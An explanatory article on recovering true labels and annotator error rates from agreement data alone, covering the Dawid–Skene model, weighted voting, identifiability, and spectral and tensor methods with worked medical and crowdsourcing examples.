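# Recovering true labels from agreement alone: when unlabeled votes determine the truth and when they cannot

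## What is the problem of finding true labels without an answer key?

Researchers in many fields classify items by asking several fallible judges about each one. Doctors grade the same patients, laboratories run two tests on the same blood sample, and online workers tag the same photographs. Often no answer key exists, so researchers cannot measure the judges' accuracy directly and have only the record of who agreed with whom. Statistical theory addresses how much researchers can infer from that record about the judges' reliability and the right answers.

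Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied the problem in patient records, where many entries are subject to measurement error. Their model estimates each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the data. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of the five read every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades. The first patient received seven 1s, while the third received three 1s and four 2s.

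The task is to infer, from these 315 grades alone, each patient's true class and how often each anaesthetist mistakes one class for another. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known, because one could count each anaesthetist's errors against the true classes, or use the error rates to weigh the grades. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used the expectation–maximization algorithm, which alternates between estimating the classes and estimating the error rates until the estimates settle.

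Measuring how often the judges agree is not enough. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. In a milder case they mention, annotators marking names in a collection of texts tended to miss the same hard names, which raised their agreement above what their accuracy warranted.

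Several disciplines developed this mathematics separately. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed latent class analysis, which explains correlations between questionnaire answers by each respondent's unobserved class. In medicine, Hui and Walter worked out the accuracy of two tests without a perfect test to compare them against, in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980). Romney, Weller and Batchelder addressed the anthropologist's version in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), where the interviewer knows neither the answers to the questions nor how much each informant knows. Crowdsourcing then brought the problem to an industrial scale. According to Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the image collection ImageNet contains about 14 million annotations from some 25,000 online workers.

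### The Dawid–Skene model

An *item* is anything that needs a label, such as a patient or a photograph. An *annotator* is anything that assigns one, such as a person, a medical test, a trained classifier or a fixed rule. Each item belongs to one of K possible classes. Its correct class is its *true label* Y, and nobody observes Y. There are M annotators, and X_i is annotator i's vote.

The model has two kinds of parameter. The *prior* π_k is the share of items whose true class is k (in medicine, the prevalence). The *confusion matrix* of annotator i is a table whose entry θ_i(k, l) is the probability that the annotator answers l when the truth is k. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the anaesthesia data, the row for class 1 in the first anaesthetist's matrix was 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. That anaesthetist grades a true 1 correctly 86% of the time and, when wrong, usually answers 2.

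Dawid and Skene's model assumes *conditional independence*, which means that for someone who already knows an item's true label, one annotator's vote does not help predict another's. The votes themselves will usually be correlated, because accurate annotators all follow the same truth. An invented survey in Lazarsfeld's tradition shows the same pattern. Of 500 people who read journal A, 52% also read journal B, compared with 28% of 500 people who do not read A. Among the highly educated, however, 60% read B whether or not they read A, and among the others 20% do, again regardless of whether they read A. Education accounts for the whole correlation, as the true label does in Dawid and Skene's model.

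Under conditional independence, the probability of a set of votes on an item of known class is a product, with one factor per annotator. Because nobody knows the class, the model averages over the possibilities:

Pr(X_1 = x_1, …, X_M = x_M) = Σ_k π_k · θ_1(k, x_1) · θ_2(k, x_2) · … · θ_M(k, x_M)

The likelihood of the data set is the product of this expression over all items, and fitting the model means finding the π and θ that maximize it. The number of unknowns grows quickly because each confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free entries. With five anaesthetists and four classes, the matrices have 60 free entries and the prior has 3, which makes 63 numbers to estimate.

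The *one-coin model* is a much smaller special case. Annotator i is right with a single probability p_i whatever the true class, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers:

Pr(X_i = l | Y = k) = p_i if l = k, and (1 − p_i)/(K − 1) otherwise

With two classes, it is convenient to replace accuracy p_i with *skill*, a_i = 2p_i − 1. A perfect annotator has skill 1, a guesser has skill 0, and an annotator who is usually wrong has negative skill. An annotator is *better than chance* if they are right more often than a guesser, which with two classes means p_i > 1/2, or equivalently a_i > 0. Some theorems require every annotator to be better than chance, and others require it only of most.

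The one-coin model is a crude description of a medical test, which may rarely miss a disease yet often raise false alarms. The full model allows these two error rates to differ. Conditional independence is the more serious assumption because both versions of the model make it. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call it debatable in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, but note that the model has been useful in practice.

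### Majority voting and Condorcet's jury theorem

The obvious way to combine votes is to take the most common answer, which requires no parameters. Its classical justification is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement, in which voters choose between two alternatives and each is correct independently with the same probability p > 1/2. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the (odd) number of voters and tends to 1.

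Suppose voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of three is right if all three are right (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. Five voters reach 83.7%, eleven reach 92.2% and twenty-five reach about 98%. As the panel grows, this probability approaches 100%, because the law of large numbers implies that the share of correct votes settles at 70%, which is above half. If voters are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that probability further.

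Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot prevents jurors from copying one another, but they have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar misleads them together. If we condition on these common causes as well as on guilt or innocence, treating trials with a lying witness as a separate category, the votes within that category may be independent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, jurors in such trials are probably wrong more often than right, which violates the assumption of competence. Dawid and Skene's model conditions only on the true label, so common causes of error can still make the votes dependent.

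### Weighting votes by accuracy

When the two classes are equally common and all annotators are equally accurate (and better than chance), no rule beats the plain majority; *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) contains a short proof. With unequal annotators the majority wastes information. Code the two classes as +1 and −1. By Bayes' rule, each vote from annotator i multiplies the odds in favour of the answer given by p_i/(1 − p_i). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the best guess is the sign of

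Σ_i x_i · log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

where x_i is the vote of annotator i. If the classes are not equally common, one adds the logarithm of the prior odds. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the optimality of this rule to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush. A guesser gets weight zero. An annotator who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote for the opposite answer.

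Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. The weights, in natural logarithms, are 2.20 for the first and 0.41 for each of the rest, so the four together (1.62) cannot outvote the one. The weighted rule therefore always follows the best annotator and is right 90% of the time, while a plain majority of all five is right only 79% of the time.

In the full model, the weight of an annotator's vote depends on both the label chosen and the class being scored. A vote for l by annotator i adds log θ_i(k, l) to the score of each class k, which also includes the log prior. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with two classes, where class 1 makes up 20% of the items. Two annotators vote for class 1 and a third votes for class 2. The third rarely mistakes a true 1 for a 2 (probability 0.1) and usually recognises a true 2 (probability 0.8),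 so this vote multiplies the odds of class 2 by eight. The other two votes multiply the odds of class 1 by only about 1.9 and 2.2. After including the prior, which favours class 2 by four to one, the probability of class 1 is 0.11, even though it won the majority vote.

### Identifiability, estimation and the labels themselves

This weighting requires known accuracies, which in Dawid and Skene's setting have to come from the votes. Discussions of the model often conflate three separate questions: whether the distribution of votes determines the parameters, whether a limited number of votes is enough to estimate them, and whether anyone can then tell the label of a particular item.

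Start with the labels, and suppose an oracle has supplied every parameter exactly. Three independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, and the two classes are equally common. They will split two to one on 63% of items, and on those items the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single annotator. Even a unanimous vote is right just 93% of the time. More items do nothing to change this, because each item still has only three votes. Berend and Kontorovich put the general point in terms of a quantity they call the committee potential,

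Φ = Σ_i (p_i − 1/2) · log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

and prove that the optimal rule errs with probability at most exp(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]). The lower bound is positive for any finite panel without a perfect (or perfectly wrong) member. For small panels the bounds are too loose to be of much practical use: five annotators at 70% have Φ of about 0.85, which places the error somewhere between 0.3% and 65%, when it is really 16%. For 101 such annotators Φ is about 17 and the error is below 0.02%.

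The anaesthesia data look much better than the three-annotator example, since each patient has seven grades from fairly accurate doctors. In Pullin and colleagues' fit, the true class of 40 of the 45 patients is almost certain. The third patient, with three 1s and four 2s, has a 39% probability of being class 1 and a 61% probability of being class 2. Some of the certainty is questionable, though, because three of the seven grades come from the same anaesthetist. The model treats these grades as independent given the patient's true class, but a doctor who misreads a form once may well misread it the same way a few weeks later.

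Estimation error depends on sample size. Even with an answer key, an annotator who gets 80 of 100 items right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%. Without a key, the same votes must also be used to infer the labels, which makes the estimates less certain, especially for rare classes. The fitted model assigns only one of the 45 patients to class 4, so an anaesthetist who read the forms once supplies one grade towards the class 4 row of their confusion matrix. The default assumptions that Pullin and colleagues build into the fit count for about eight imaginary grades, so they mostly determine the estimates for that row.

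Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, ask whether exact knowledge of the distribution of the votes, as if from infinitely many items, would determine a model's parameters. The parameters are *identifiable* if no two different sets of them produce the same distribution. This is never strictly true of the Dawid–Skene model, because swapping the names of the hidden classes, and rearranging the confusion matrices to match, changes no observable frequency. Statisticians therefore usually settle for identifiability up to such renaming. They often also settle for *generic* identifiability, which allows exceptions so rare that randomly drawn parameters have probability zero of being one.

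A first check is whether the data provide at least as many free frequencies as there are unknowns. Hui and Walter applied two tests in two populations with different disease rates, which gives six free frequencies for six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences). Passing this check does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite an example of Goodman's with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 parameters and 15 free frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data.

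When only two annotators label items from one population, their votes can fail to determine the true labels. Suppose the classes are equally common, both annotators follow the one-coin model, and they agree 82% of the time over an unlimited number of items. Each could be right 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or one could be perfect and the other right 82% of the time. The votes can't distinguish these cases, because the agreement rate is the same and each annotator gives each answer half the time in both. But when the annotators disagree, the two answers are equally likely to be true in the first case, while the perfect annotator is right in the second.

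## How can three annotators reveal their own accuracy?

If two annotators agree 82% of the time, they could be equally good, or one of them could be perfect. A third annotator who is better than chance and makes independent errors can show which is true. The third will agree with both equally often if they are equally good, and more often with the perfect one if one is perfect.

To turn this into a formula, code the two answers as +1 and −1. The product X_i X_j is then +1 when annotators i and j agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average m_ij = E[X_i X_j] is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. In the one-coin model, annotator i's average vote on an item with true label Y is (2p_i − 1)Y, or a_i Y. Conditional independence allows us to multiply these averages for two annotators, and since Y² = 1,

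m_ij = a_i a_j

Three annotators give three such equations. Multiplying the two that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other skills:

a_1² = m_12 · m_13 / m_23

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two annotators agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The corresponding products of skills are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who knows only the agreement rates can compute 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, take the square root to get a_1 = 0.8, and conclude that annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives skills of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two.

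The square root does not determine the sign of the skill, so researchers usually assume that most annotators are better than chance. The formula also relies heavily on independence. If annotators 1 and 2 copy from each other, m_12 rises and both look more accurate than they are.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds an estimator on this triplet formula. For each worker, it uses the pair of other workers whose answers are most strongly correlated, because dividing by a value of m_23 close to zero would magnify sampling error. The paper also shows that three informative workers are necessary. If everyone except workers 1 and 2 is guessing, the distribution of votes depends only on the product a_1 a_2, so a_1 and a_2 cannot be determined separately, even with unlimited data.

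In one simulation, 50 workers each answered about a quarter of 10,000 questions. One worker was perfect, two were right 77.5% of the time, and the other 47 guessed. Majority voting got 44.1% of the questions wrong. Weighting the votes by estimated skill reduced this to 28.4%, the same as weighting by the true skills. On 42% of the questions, none of the three informative workers gave an answer. The results on six real datasets were much less impressive. The error rate fell from 14% under majority voting to 3% on one dataset and from 24% to 18% on another, but on the other four, none of the algorithms tested clearly beat the majority. On one of these, the triplet method's error rate was 38%, compared with 10% for the majority.

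### Why two annotators are too few

The one-coin model suits medical tests poorly, so epidemiologists describe a test by its *sensitivity*, the probability that a sick person tests positive, and its *specificity*, the probability that a healthy person tests negative. Each annotator now has two unknown numbers, and the prevalence is one more, so M annotators bring 2M + 1 unknowns. Their yes-or-no votes can form 2^M patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, leaving 2^M − 1 free frequencies. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, tabulate the two counts:

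| Annotators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Free frequencies | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

With two annotators there are three frequencies for five unknowns, so researchers must supply at least two facts from elsewhere. When comparing a new test with an established one, they often treat the established test's sensitivity and specificity as known, or even as perfect. If the established test makes mistakes, treating it as perfect attributes them to the new test and overestimates the new test's error rates.

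Three is the smallest number of annotators that gives as many equations as unknowns. Goodman's example showed that matching these counts does not guarantee a unique solution, so the seven equations are worth solving explicitly.

### Solving for sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Write ψ_i for annotator i's sensitivity and η_i for the specificity, and let b be the average true label, which is the share of positive items minus the share of negative ones. The natural generalisation of skill is a_i = ψ_i + η_i − 1, which equals 2p_i − 1 when the annotator is equally accurate on both classes. On items with true label Y, the average vote is (ψ_i − η_i) + a_i Y. The first term is a constant lean towards one answer. Subtracting the annotator's overall average vote μ_i removes it and leaves a_i(Y − b). The covariance of two annotators' votes is therefore

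E[(X_i − μ_i)(X_j − μ_j)] = (1 − b²) a_i a_j

where 1 − b² is the variance of the true label. Applying the triplet formula to covariances gives (1 − b²)a_1² in place of a_1². This is enough to rank the annotators, since the extra factor is the same for everyone, but it understates their skill when one class is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, then b = −0.9 and an annotator with a skill of 0.8 appears to have a skill of only 0.35.

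To correct for this, one needs to know b. Sometimes a health survey has already measured the prevalence. When it has not, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show that the votes of three annotators taken together supply it. Their third central moment is

E[(X_1 − μ_1)(X_2 − μ_2)(X_3 − μ_3)] = −2b(1 − b²) a_1 a_2 a_3

Let v_i = √(1 − b²) · a_i, which is the quantity that the triplet formula returns. Dividing the third moment by v_1 v_2 v_3 cancels the skills and leaves α = −2b/√(1 − b²), so that

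b = −α/√(4 + α²)

When the two classes are equally common, α is zero. When positive items are rare, α is positive, because on a small number of items all the annotators tend to swing towards +1 together. Once b is known, the average votes separate the two kinds of error:

ψ_i = ½[1 + μ_i + v_i √((1 − b)/(1 + b))] and η_i = ½[1 − μ_i + v_i √((1 + b)/(1 − b))]

Three means, three covariances and one third moment determine three sensitivities, three specificities and one prevalence, apart from the choice of sign. The solution fails if any annotator is guessing, because the formulas then divide by zero.

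We can try this on data from Walter and Irwig. Three radiologists independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 male workers in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

| Readers who reported thickening | Men |
|---|---|
| None | 1,513 |
| Reader 1 only | 23 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
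| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
| All three | 34 |

The covariances are 0.094 for readers 1 and 2, 0.115 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.093 for readers 2 and 3. The triplet formula gives v = 0.342, 0.276 and 0.336 for readers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The third moment is 0.124, so α is 3.93 and b is −0.891, which means 5.4% of the men have the condition. The readers' skills are 0.75, 0.61 and 0.74 respectively. Reader 1 misses 23.5% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1.1% of healthy men. Reader 2 misses 36% and raises false alarms on 3.5%. Walter and Irwig obtained the same figures by maximizing the likelihood numerically.

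Scoring each reader against the majority would have substantially underestimated their miss rates. Walter and Irwig used majority opinion as a starting point, which gave miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, while the fitted values are 24%, 36% and 25%. The majority also misses cases, and a reader who misses the same case is scored as correct.

The fitted miss rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men have the condition. Walter and Irwig point out that readers 1 and 3 may look better than reader 2 because they share errors. The model estimates seven parameters from seven free frequencies, so it fits these counts perfectly and leaves no degrees of freedom to test that explanation.

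### Many annotators and the spectral view

A panel of 100 annotators contains 161,700 triplets, and in a finite sample they will all give slightly different answers. Spectral methods use the whole table of covariances at once. For the three annotators with skills 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and equally common classes, write out every product a_i a_j, including each skill multiplied by itself:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
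|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| **2** | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| **3** | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Every row is a multiple of (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), so the matrix has *rank one*. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the leading eigenvector is the one it stretches most. Here the leading eigenvector is (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), up to scale, so sorting its entries ranks the annotators. The covariance matrix of real votes matches this table only off the diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the annotators' own variances, which are all 1 in this example and carry no information about skill. The triplet formula can be seen as filling in each missing diagonal entry.

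Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, applied the same idea to items, using readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to identify abusive comments on a website. For each pair of comments, they count the readers who rated both the same way and subtract those who rated them differently. Under the one-coin model, the expected result is the sum of the squared skills if the two comments belong to the same class, and minus that sum if they do not. The signs in the leading eigenvector of the matrix of these results therefore sort the comments into two groups. To tell which group is abusive, they need to know of one reader who is right more than half the time.

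This method needs the one-coin model, but it doesn't require good and bad comments to be equally common. A reader who gives everything a thumbs-up makes all comments look alike, and real readers surely differ in how lenient they are. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method only in simulations where readers followed the model. With 1,000 readers each rating about 5% of 5,000 comments, the error rate fell to zero once the average squared skill reached 0.3, which corresponds to readers who are right about 77% of the time.

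Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, return to the annotator-by-annotator matrix and allow sensitivity and specificity to differ. They assume that the annotators, which are trained classifiers, are conditionally independent in every pair, and that the items are drawn independently from one population. They suggest choosing the sign by assuming that most classifiers are better than random. To fill in the diagonal, they take logarithms, which turns each product of two skills into a sum, and solve for all the skills together by least squares. The resulting eigenvector ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, but does not give the accuracies themselves, because the factor 1 − b² is unknown.

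Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers labelling 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The best classifier had the largest entry in the eigenvector in at least 80% of runs, and one of the five largest in more than 99%. This is a good result for so few items, because even scoring the classifiers against the true labels of all 600 would sometimes rank the wrong one first.

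They also use the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. These approximate the optimal logarithmic weights well when every classifier is close to guessing, but less well when one stands out. In the earlier panel, one annotator is right 90% of the time and four are right 60% of the time. Their skills are 0.8 and 0.2, so the vote is tied when the four weak annotators unite against the strong one. The optimal weights favour the strong annotator, who is right in 64% of such cases.

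Parisi and colleagues trained 33 standard machine-learning algorithms on different subsets of 17 real datasets from medicine, biology, engineering, finance and sociology. Where independence approximately held, the covariance matrix was close to rank one, and its leading eigenvalue accounted for more than 80% of the total. That share was only about 51% in several datasets where many classifiers were barely better than random. In two others, one built from Enron data and one from the music service Last.fm, many classifiers made identical errors. Still, on every dataset, the expectation–maximization algorithm did at least as well starting from the eigenvector-weighted vote as from the plain majority.

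Jaffe and colleagues remove the main limitation of this approach. They estimate b from the third moment, which lets them recover each classifier's sensitivity and specificity and use the exact optimal weights. This requires a stronger assumption, that classifiers are independent in triplets as well as in pairs. They can also find b by trying a range of values, working out the accuracies each implies, and keeping the value that makes the observed votes most likely. This second method requires all the classifiers to be jointly independent, but it was more accurate than the third moment in simulations with ten classifiers.

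Their main test on real data used 19,000 telescope records, which the classifiers sorted into high-energy gamma rays and background. Each of ten algorithms trained on its own random 200 records. Over 30 repetitions, the exact weights beat the eigenvector weights every time, by about two percentage points of balanced accuracy on average, and both did much better than majority voting. They found a similar gain over the eigenvector weights on four other datasets, but acknowledge that the classifiers' errors were clearly not independent.

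### Two tests in two populations

A doctor comparing a new test with an old one often has no third test. Hui and Walter instead use a second population in which the disease is more or less common. The two populations together give six free frequencies, and there are six unknowns to estimate only if each test is equally accurate in both populations.

The population acts as the third annotator. Suppose one population consists of schoolchildren and the other of patients in a tuberculosis hospital. Being in the hospital is evidence of tuberculosis, just as a positive test is. The share of people who test positive rises from the first population to the second by the test's skill times the difference in prevalence. Comparing this rise for the two tests gives the ratio of their skills, and the covariance of the tests within each population then determines the remaining unknowns. If the prevalences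 are equal, knowing which population someone belongs to is no more informative than a random guess, and the method fails.

Hui and Walter's example compared the standard Mantoux skin test for tuberculosis with the newer Tine test. The data covered 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from the Missouri State Sanatorium. The share of positive results rose from 3.2% in the school district to 69.4% in the sanatorium for Mantoux, and from 4.1% to 69.9% for Tine. These increases are similar, so the tests distinguish people with tuberculosis from those without it almost equally well. The full solution gives a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. It also shows that Mantoux misses 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%, with false-positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6%.

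As a check, Hui and Walter looked at 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine 3.3%, well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the evidence is not fully independent because the confirmed cases come from the same study as the sanatorium data. It also cannot rule out shared errors, since two tests can each miss 3% of patients whether or not they miss the same ones. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests, so both could easily miss a patient whose skin reacts weakly.

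The requirement of equal accuracy is just as hard to meet. Hospital patients tend to be sicker than patients found by screening, and advanced disease is usually easier to detect. Splitting one population into subgroups, as Hui and Walter suggest, may not avoid the problem. In Walter and Irwig's example, breast density changes with age, so a mammogram's error rates may differ between age groups.

Hui and Walter's estimates can be badly wrong if the tests' error rates differ between populations. Suppose two independent tests never raise false alarms. Each detects 90% of cases in a hospital where 70% of people are ill, but only 60% of cases in a town where 10% are ill, because the cases there are milder. The equations have an exact solution, which gives both tests a sensitivity of 91% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and puts the prevalence in the town at 4%, less than half the true figure.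 Because this solution fits all six frequencies exactly, the mistake can't be detected from them. Adding more populations helps only if the error rates are constant, since each new population then brings three frequencies and only one new unknown, its prevalence. If the error rates can differ, each population has five unknowns and only three frequencies.

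## What changes when there are more than two possible answers?

When there are two possible answers, an agreement rate captures almost everything about how a pair of annotators vote together, but with three or more it omits which wrong answers they give. Even the full table of the pair's joint answers does not determine their confusion matrices.

Let A_i be annotator i's confusion matrix turned on its side, so that column k lists the probability of each answer when the true class is k. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the prior π_1, …, π_K on its diagonal. Under conditional independence, the table of joint answers of annotators 1 and 2 is

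R_12 = A_1 D A_2ᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For any invertible matrix G, we can also write R_12 = (A_1 G)(G⁻¹ D A_2ᵀ). Most choices of G produce negative "probabilities", so we can discard them, but G = A_1⁻¹ always survives. It turns the first factor into the confusion matrix of a perfect annotator.

Suppose three classes are equally common, and two annotators are each right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly. Over 3,000 items, the expected counts are:

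| | Annotator 2 answers 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1 answers 1** | 660 | 170 | 170 |
| **2** | 170 | 660 | 170 |
| **3** | 170 | 170 | 660 |

A perfect annotator 1 and an annotator 2 who is right 66% of the time would produce exactly the same table.

Adding annotators gives more pairwise tables but doesn't remove all of this freedom. Each table is the product of A_i D^½ and the transpose of A_j D^½, so multiplying every A_i D^½ on the right by the same rotation matrix Q leaves all the tables unchanged. With two classes, a rotation has one angle, which corresponds to the single unknown b that Jaffe and colleagues needed a third moment to find. With three classes it has three angles, and with ten it has 45. If every annotator sometimes gives every answer in every class, small rotations keep all the probabilities positive, so infinitely many choices of the A_i and D fit the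 pairwise tables, however many annotators there are.

### What a third annotator adds

Suppose a third annotator answers 1 on 70% of class 1 items, 20% of class 2 items and 10% of class 3 items. Here are the first two annotators' votes on the 1,000 items that annotator 3 labels 1:

| | Annotator 2 answers 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1 answers 1** | 451 | 73 | 66 |
| **2** | 73 | 136 | 31 |
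| **3** | 66 | 31 | 73 |

Annotator 1 cannot be perfect. If annotator 1 were, the votes of annotators 2 and 3 would be independent on the items that annotator 1 labels 2. But on those items, annotator 3 answers 1 on 73 of the 170 that annotator 2 labels 1 (43%), and on only 136 of the 660 that annotator 2 labels 2 (21%).

The same comparison gives the full solution. Let g_k be the probability that annotator 3 answers 1 when the true class is k. Written as probabilities, the second table is T = A_1 D diag(g) A_2ᵀ, which differs from R_12 only by the diagonal matrix in the middle. Multiplying by the inverse of R_12 removes both the prior and annotator 2:

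T R_12⁻¹ = A_1 diag(g) A_1⁻¹

The columns of A_1 are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the g_k are its eigenvalues. In the example, the matrix is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.716 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| 0.066 | 0.194 | −0.020 |
| 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.090 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries add up to 1, are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which are annotator 1's answer probabilities for each class. Annotator 1's overall answer frequencies equal A_1 π, which gives the prior, and R_12 then gives A_2. Annotator 3's other answers produce matrices with the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues give the remaining entries of A_3. This method is called *simultaneous diagonalisation*.

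If annotator 3 is equally likely to answer 1 in two of the classes, two eigenvalues are equal and the method cannot separate their eigenvectors. Using a weighted mixture of annotator 3's answers usually breaks the tie, but not if each of those answers has the same probability in both classes.

### Kruskal's theorem

Diagonalisation needs A_1 and A_2 to be invertible. A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s covers more cases. The joint answers of three annotators form a K × K × K tensor, a table with three indices:

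Pr(X_1 = u, X_2 = v, X_3 = w) = Σ_k π_k A_1(u, k) A_2(v, k) A_3(w, k)

Each class k contributes a table in which every entry is the product of one number for u, one for v and one for w. Such a table has *rank one*, so the tensor is a sum of K rank-one tables, one for each class. An ordinary two-way table of rank K ≥ 2 has infinitely many such decompositions, but a three-way table often has only one.

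The *Kruskal rank* of A_i is the largest number r such that every set of r columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. It can be lower than the ordinary rank. If an annotator separates class 1 perfectly from the rest but treats classes 2 and 3 identically, the ordinary rank is 2 and the Kruskal rank is 1. Writing κ_i for the Kruskal rank of A_i, Allman and colleagues state the result for hidden classes: if every class has a positive share of the items and

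κ_1 + κ_2 + κ_3 ≥ 2K + 2

then the votes determine the prior and all three confusion matrices, up to renaming the classes.

Three invertible confusion matrices each have Kruskal rank K, so their ranks add up to 3K, which meets the required total of 2K + 2 whenever K is at least 2. With two classes the ranks must total at least 6, so none of the three annotators can be a guesser. With more classes, the annotators don't all need full rank. Three classes require a total of 8, so one annotator can have Kruskal rank 2 if the other two have rank 3. That annotator could even answer only yes or no, as long as the probability of a yes is different for each of the three classes.

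For M annotators, the condition becomes κ_1 + … + κ_M ≥ 2K + M − 1. It applies to the joint table of the whole panel, which is too large to estimate cell by cell. With ten annotators and five classes, the table has almost ten million cells. Practical methods therefore combine the tables of many triplets of annotators or merge the annotators into three groups, according to the 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues.

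### Whitening and the tensor power method

Diagonalisation becomes unstable in real data when two eigenvalues are close together. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that uses the whole tensor at once, and *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) adapts it to crowdsourcing.

Zhang and colleagues first divide the workers into three groups and average the votes within each, so each group acts as a single annotator. This keeps the tensor small, but averaging can lose information. If one worker is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task and another is right 20% of the time, their average accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

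The next step gives the three groups a common confusion matrix. Multiplying the first group's votes by A_3 A_1⁻¹ makes their average in each class match the third group's, and R_32 R_12⁻¹ supplies this matrix without anyone having to know A_1 or A_3. The second group gets the same treatment. If c_k is column k of A_3, the adjusted votes have second and third moments

M_2 = Σ_k π_k c_k c_kᵀ and M_3 = Σ_k π_k c_k ⊗ c_k ⊗ c_k

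where ⊗ multiplies the entries of the vectors in every combination to form a tensor.

The columns c_k are not usually perpendicular, which makes them hard to find. *Whitening* uses M_2 to calculate a matrix W such that Wᵀ M_2 W is the identity. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns the vectors √π_k c_k into perpendicular vectors of length 1. The only remaining unknown is the rotation that pairwise tables cannot determine, which can be calculated from the third moment.

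The *tensor power method* finds the rotation by starting from a random vector, multiplying it into two of the three sides of the whitened tensor, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each step squares the vector's component along each of the perpendicular directions and multiplies it by 1/√π_k. Suppose the classes are equally common and the starting components are in the ratio 6 : 5 : 4. The second component begins at 0.83 of the first and falls to 0.69, 0.48, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003 over five steps. The third shrinks faster. Once all but one of the components are negligible, the algorithm subtracts the term for the remaining direction from the tensor and looks for the next direction.

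Each direction has an eigenvalue of 1/√π_k, which gives the prior π_k, and reversing the whitening gives c_k. The classes come out in arbitrary order, so Zhang and colleagues name them by assuming the correct answer is the most common one within each group. They then find each worker's confusion matrix from the joint table of that worker and another group, and use the results as a starting point for expectation–maximization.

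### Annotators with fewer answers than classes

A yes-or-no annotator's matrix has only two rows, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2. Three such annotators therefore can't satisfy Kruskal's condition for three classes. Whitening also fails. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that it requires at least as many possible answers as hidden classes.

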